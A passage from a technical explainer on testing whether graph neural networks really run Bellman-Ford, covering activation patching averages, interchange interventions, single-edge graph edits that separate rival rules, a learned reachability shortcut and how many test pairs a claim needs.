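With a plain average, the connection seems to have no effect, even though it carries the whole difference in both pairs. Taking the absolute value after averaging, as MINAR does, wouldn't help, because the average is already 0. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value for each pair before averaging. This prevents cancellation, but it also turns random errors into positive scores. A neuron whose estimates vary between −0.1 and 0.1 by chance would get a positive average.

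Dividing by the correct change solves both problems. Real effects then have the same sign in every pair and add up, while random errors still tend to cancel. Control edits have no correct change to divide by, so their raw effects need a separate average. That average shows how large a score can be when the output should not change.

The squared-error loss that He and colleagues used for distances also prevents this kind of cancellation. Reversing an edit reverses the sign of both the difference in activations and the gap between the two predictions, which is a factor in the loss's gradient, so their product keeps its sign. The disadvantage is that large edits dominate. Raising sa to 6 changes c's distance by 2, four times as much as lowering sb to 2.5, so it could count sixteen times as much for a connection that carries c's distance to the output.

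Pairs with different effects shouldn't be averaged together either. An edit within the tolerance, one that changes a distance and one that changes a predecessor may involve different neurons, and a neuron that matters in only one group can get a low overall score.

Even a well-chosen average can be unstable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact patching effects in GPT-2 and found that a connection's effect typically varied between inputs by about half its average. With attribution patching, the variation was often larger than the average. When they resampled the data and repeated the search in GPT-2 and two larger language models, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of only 0.56. Circuits also changed with how much the two inputs differed, so one-edge studies should report how much their edits changed the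 edge weights.

Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on at least 100 resampled data sets and tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. With one-edge edits, an experimenter should resample whole graphs instead of individual pairs. Twenty edited versions of the same graph share most of their routes and distances, so they provide much less evidence than one edit to each of twenty different graphs.

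## Testing whether the network follows the claimed algorithm

If copying b's state from one run into the other changes c's predecessor, c's output depends on that state. This doesn't show that the state holds b's distance, or that c adds the weight of edge bc to it and compares the sum with the route through a, because many other methods in which b influences c would produce the same result.

A stronger test, called an interchange intervention, makes the same swap in the exact algorithm and in the network, then compares the two answers. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduced this test to study how a language model decides whether one sentence follows from another. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) connected it to the theory of causal abstraction,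 which defines when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated one.

Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers. The claim is that one internal location stores the sum of the first two. For the input 1, 2, 3, the network outputs 6. If the value at that location is replaced with its value for the input 4, 5, 6, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which neither input gives by itself.

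For graphs, let $A$ be the exact algorithm, $N$ the network, $V$ a variable such as b's distance after step 1, and $L$ the place in the network that supposedly stores it. The claim predicts that

$$A_{V \leftarrow G'}(G) = N_{L \leftarrow G'}(G)$$

for every pair of graphs, where the subscript means that $V$ or $L$ takes its value from the run on $G'$ while everything else runs on $G$. The share of tested pairs for which this holds is the interchange intervention accuracy. A recovery score, by contrast, compares the patched network only with its own two runs.

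### Crossing two edits

A pair of graphs that differs only in sb often can't distinguish between rival explanations. Suppose the donor graph gives sb a weight of 1, so that b's distance is 1 and c's is 4. Copying b's distance into the original run after step 1 makes exact Bellman-Ford give c a distance of 4, which is also the donor's answer. But the message from c to b in step 1 already contains the weight of bc, so b's state might hold the full length of the route to c, and copying that state would also give 4.

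Two different edits of the same graph distinguish these explanations. In the donor, edge sb again has weight 1. In the receiving graph, sb keeps its weight of 5, but bc has weight 1.5. The distances below come from the exact algorithm, except for the last row, which follows from the rival explanation.

| Run | Distance of b | Distance of c |
|---|---|---|
| Donor, sb = 1 | 1 | 4, from b |
| Receiver, bc = 1.5 | 5 | 6, from a |
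| Receiver with b's distance from the donor | 1 | 2.5, from b |
| Receiver, if b's state holds the finished route length | – | 4, from b |

Each graph is still one edge away from the original, so the vertices match. The distance 2.5 appears in neither stored run, and producing it requires combining the copied distance with the receiver's own weight for bc.

A swap tests very little if it doesn't change the algorithm's answer. For example, copying a's distance between the graphs where edge sb has weight 5 and 2.5 changes nothing in Bellman-Ford, so a network that ignored the patched location would still match the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues call a pair impactful if the swap does change the answer. Experimenters should report accuracy on impactful pairs separately, because a data set full of other pairs can produce a high score for the wrong location.

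### Edits that separate rival rules

A simple alternative to Bellman-Ford compares only edge weights. When the search first reaches a vertex, this rule connects it through the lightest edge to a neighbour that the search has already reached. In the original graph, it connects c to b because bc weighs 3 and ac weighs 4, whereas Bellman-Ford connects c to a.

The weight-only rule ignores sb when it chooses for c, so lowering sb to 2.5 leaves its choice at b, while Bellman-Ford's choice changes from a to b. Raising bc to 4.5 changes the rule's choice from b to a, while Bellman-Ford's stays at a. A network that changes its choice after the first edit but not the second is unlikely to use the weight-only rule.

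Between these two methods lies a range of others. Suppose a network multiplies each neighbour's distance by a constant γ before adding the edge's weight. With $w$ as the weight of sb, c compares 2γ + 4 with γ$w$ + 3 in step 2 and picks b when

$$w < 2 + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

| γ | c picks b when sb is below |
|---|---|
| 1 (Bellman-Ford) | 3 |
| 0.9 | 3.11 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0 (edge weights only) | any weight |

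An experimenter can gradually lower the weight of sb, note where the network's prediction for c changes, and calculate γ from the weight at that switch. A mild fault moves the switch only slightly, so many graphs are needed to distinguish the fault from ordinary errors near a tie. Scaling distances and weights by the same factor does not move the switch. The network of Nerem and colleagues rescales distances at each step, but in the ideal solution it rescales the next step's weights to match, so the switch stays at 3.

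**Bellman-Ford and Dijkstra** give the same final distances, but Bellman-Ford's timing depends on the number of edges and Dijkstra's on the distances. The table gives the exact distances of c and d, with processing s counted as Dijkstra's first step.

| After step | Bellman-Ford, sb = 5 | Bellman-Ford, sb = 1 | Dijkstra, sb = 5 | Dijkstra, sb = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | –, – | –, – | –, – | –, – |
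| 2 | 6, 11 | 4, 7 | 6, – | 4, 7 |
| 3 | 6, 7 | 4, 5 | 6, 11 | 4, 7 |
| 4 | 6, 7 | 4, 5 | 6, 7 | 4, 5 |

Under Bellman-Ford, d gets its first distance in step 2 in both graphs. Under Dijkstra, lowering the weight of edge sb to 1 makes d get its first distance in step 2 instead of step 3.

Mirjanić and colleagues forced a trained network to stop early or run longer, which gave indirect evidence about timing. Accuracy fell sharply when the network stopped early and somewhat when it ran longer. They concluded that the network considers new vertices at the same step as Bellman-Ford. However, message passing along edges can't reach a vertex any sooner than Bellman-Ford does, so stopping early would harm almost any method. Comparing when d first gets a distance in the two graphs is a more specific test.

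### Three faulty versions of Bellman-Ford

In the same 2023 study, Mirjanić and colleagues compared a trained network's final predictions with those of the true algorithm and three faulty versions:

- **Greedy-Ford** compares edge weights instead of full distances.
- **Decay-Ford** scales distances by a constant.
- **Noisy-Ford** adds a small amount of noise to distances.

The network's predictions were close to those of every version except Greedy-Ford, and closest to those of the true algorithm. This is good evidence against the weight-only rule, but weaker evidence against mild decay or noise, because those versions agree with Bellman-Ford on most random graphs. Edits close to a threshold, where the versions disagree, would distinguish them better.

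The network also appears to have found many correct routes and then replaced them with wrong ones, which can't be seen from its final predictions. Nearly all its wrong answers had been right at an earlier step, and only about 1% of vertices never had the right predecessor. Exact Bellman-Ford can change a predecessor several times, but it never replaces a vertex's true distance with a worse one. An experimenter should therefore keep checking the network's answers for a few steps after the algorithm has finished.

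### A shortcut that a large test set missed

He and colleagues found a clearer case of a network using the wrong method. They trained a two-step network to predict each vertex's distance from s and whether the vertex is reachable. Breadth-first search can determine reachability without using weights, and the network received a separate starting value for that task. On 300 test graphs with up to 200 vertices, its reachability accuracy was 1.00.

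The circuit they extracted had 11 connections and was almost identical to the Bellman-Ford circuit. Its parameters showed that the network computed reachability from a neuron that represents distance:

$$\text{reachability score} = -0.2927 \times \text{distance neuron} + 2.6463$$

A positive score means "reachable". The score reaches zero when the neuron's value is about 9.04, so the network classifies any vertex with a higher value as unreachable. Four more networks with different starting parameters learned circuits that worked the same way.

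The shortcut works on the test set because unreached vertices keep their starting value of 1,000, so any cut-off between the longest real distance and 1,000 would give a perfect score. Most of the training graphs were short paths with a total length of at most 9, so if the neuron holds distances at their true scale, the learned cut-off is just above the length of the longest of these paths.

Changing one edge weight should reveal the shortcut. The experimenter raises a weight on a vertex's only route until the neuron's value exceeds 9.04, and the vertex stays reachable. In a two-step network, only routes with at most two edges count, so in the example graph the only routes to b and d both use edge sb. The scores below are predicted from the published formula, not measured, and assume that the neuron's value equals the exact two-step distance.

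| Weight of sb | b: distance, score | c: distance, score | d: distance, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, +2.06 | 5, +1.18 | 8, +0.30 |
| 5 | 5, +1.18 | 6, +0.89 | 11, −0.57 |
| 10 | 10, −0.28 | 6, +0.89 | 16, −2.04 |

All three vertices are reachable at every weight, but the network should label d unreachable once the weight of sb exceeds about 3.04, and b unreachable once it exceeds about 9.04. Vertex c is a control because its route through a keeps its distance at 6 or less.

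The neuron may store distances on a different scale, so the experimenter should first plot its value against true distances and adjust these weights. If the network's distance output for d is still about 11 while the reachability answer is wrong, the network has computed the distance correctly but used it incorrectly.

An interchange intervention can then confirm the cause. In the run with sb at 5, the experimenter replaces only the distance neuron's value at d with its value from the run with sb at 2. The reachability answer should change from unreachable to reachable if the network uses the shortcut, but would stay the same if the network computed reachability separately.

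### A comparable experiment on transformers

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) reports a similar experiment on a small transformer that computes in six internal steps before answering, without writing out any reasoning. It had to start with one number and repeatedly multiply by the next input, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by 50. As with Bellman-Ford, the exact intermediate values are known and can be compared with the network's.

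Liang and Pan changed one input, then copied states from the correct run into the changed run, one position and layer at a time. With three inputs, the model must compute one intermediate value before the answer. When they changed the second input, copying a state from just before the internal steps restored up to 100% of the answers. Copying at the first internal step restored about 80%, copying at the second restored up to about 70%, and the effect faded to nothing at later steps. When they changed the third input, copying at the internal steps had no effect, but copying at the answer position could restore every answer. The model apparently computed the intermediate value early and combined it with the last input at the end.

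A decoder could read the intermediate value from all six internal steps, even though copying from the last steps had no effect. Similarly, the network may not use a vertex state even if a distance can be decoded from it.

They also swapped states between inputs that had the same last number but different intermediate values. Swapping just before the internal steps changed the answer to the donor's in 90.1% of cases, but by the fifth step this fell to 0.5%. Because the last number was the same, the donor's answer would result whether the copied state held the intermediate value or the finished answer. Using inputs with different last numbers would distinguish the two, just as crossing two edits does for graphs. For example, if the donor's intermediate value is 7 and the receiver's last number is 4, copying the intermediate value should give 7 × 4 + 1 = 29.

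With two or three rounds of the calculation, the model usually worked step by step. With four or more, only the last one or two intermediate values were readable. Liang and Pan attribute this to the task discarding information. For example, multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible remainders after division by 50, so much of the earlier history no longer affects the answer. Accuracy fell sharply with prime divisors, where no step discards information. Similarly, evidence that a graph network follows Bellman-Ford on short routes may not hold for long ones, so long routes need separate tests.

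### States that mix several variables

An interchange intervention requires knowing where the network stores a variable, but one neuron may contain parts of several variables. Suppose two neurons at b store the sum and the difference of b's distance and its depth. In the original graph, the distance is 5 and the depth is 1, so the neurons hold 6 and 4. With sb at 2.5, they hold 3.5 and 1.5. Copying only the first neuron into the original run gives 3.5 and 4, which correspond to a distance of 3.75 and a depth of −0.25. The copy transfers only half of the change in distance, and it also changes the depth, which should have stayed at 1.

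Copying both neurons avoids the problem here because the edit doesn't change b's depth. One-edge edits have this advantage whenever only one variable differs at a vertex, because swapping the whole state then swaps just that variable. But the state may also contain things the exact algorithm doesn't track, such as the raw weight of edge sb.

Distributed alignment search, the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), looks for a variable spread over several neurons. It learns a rotation of the state, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the state back. Training adjusts the rotation until the network's answers after each swap match the algorithm's as often as possible.

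This search can find a match that the network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain that one direction in a state may distinguish the inputs without affecting the output, while another controls the output. A learned map can connect the two, so that swaps produce the predicted answers through a link that is absent from the network's normal computation. They found such false matches in language models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using only linear maps. They note that with unrestricted nonlinear maps, any network can match any algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) also warns that a formally valid map may be so entangled that it explains little about the network.

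For graph networks, whole-state swaps are therefore the better starting point. An experimenter who needs a learned rotation should fit it on one set of graphs and test it on others, with kinds of edit that the fitting didn't include. Fitting another rotation of the same size to a false claim, such as the weight-only rule, gives a baseline. If the false claim scores nearly as well, a high score for Bellman-Ford is little evidence that the network runs that algorithm.

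### How many pairs a claim needs

The equation for interchange interventions covers every possible pair, but an experiment can test only a sample. *PLOT* (2026), a paper on locating variables in networks, notes that high accuracy supports a claim about the tested pairs but doesn't establish an exact match. If $n$ independent pairs all succeed, the true failure rate is below about 3/$n$, with 95% confidence. That limit is 5% after 60 successes and 1% after 300.

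The number of pairs can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because edited versions of one graph aren't independent. A graph with 60 edges and one edit per edge gives 61 graphs, including the original, which form 3,660 ordered pairs. Geiger and colleagues tested a million ordered pairs for each location they examined, but these came from 1,000 examples.

Perfect agreement is also rare. In the 2020 study, the researchers made about 7 million swaps at one location, covering every pair in the data set. The largest group of examples they found to be fully consistent with the algorithm had 98 members. Chance alone would almost never produce a group of even 20, so the match was real, but it covered a small part of the data.

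Average accuracy can hide the inputs on which a claim fails. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to evaluate the formula "(A and B) or C" and used swaps to test whether one internal location stored the result. Accuracy was about 0.78. When they grouped the inputs by which swaps succeeded, "A and B" was false for most of the successful group. The formula reduces to C on those inputs, so a location that tracks only C appears to store the whole result.

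The same can happen with shortest paths, where the weight-only rule and Bellman-Ford agree if the lightest edge into a vertex is also on the shortest route to it. An experimenter should therefore set a minimum number of impactful pairs for each kind of case and report accuracy separately for each. These kinds could include edits where the two rules disagree, long routes and narrow margins.

### Networks whose steps can be checked exactly

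Some networks can be tested without sampling. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) built one in which every vertex and edge state comes from a small fixed set. The network keeps edge weights and distances outside these states and uses them only to choose between neighbours whose states have equal priority. Each vertex receives exactly one message per step, so its next state depends only on its current state and that message.

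This leaves a finite number of cases. Breadth-first search needs only two vertex states and two edge states, so a vertex update has at most eight combinations of receiver, sender and edge states. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked every state transition in their trained networks, along with the rule for choosing a neighbour. The same cases cover graphs of any size, so the check proves that the network follows the algorithm on all graphs.

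Their test results agree with the proof. After training on graphs of at most 16 vertices, the networks solved every test graph on six tasks, including graphs with 1,600 vertices. On shortest paths, an ordinary pointer graph network solved 89.5% of graphs with 16 vertices but only 3.3% of those with 80.

The guarantee applies only to each network that someone has checked, and training may not always produce a correct one. The design also can't express some operations, such as averaging over all neighbours, in one step. The successful networks needed hints at every step. Without hints, none of the networks trained on breadth-first search reached a perfect score. The best ones tended to use their $k$ states to number the first $k$ layers around the source, but failed further out.

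A one-edge edit should reveal this limit too. Removing sb from the example graph moves b and d from the first two layers to the third. A network that can number only two layers should number both vertices correctly before the edit but not reliably after it.
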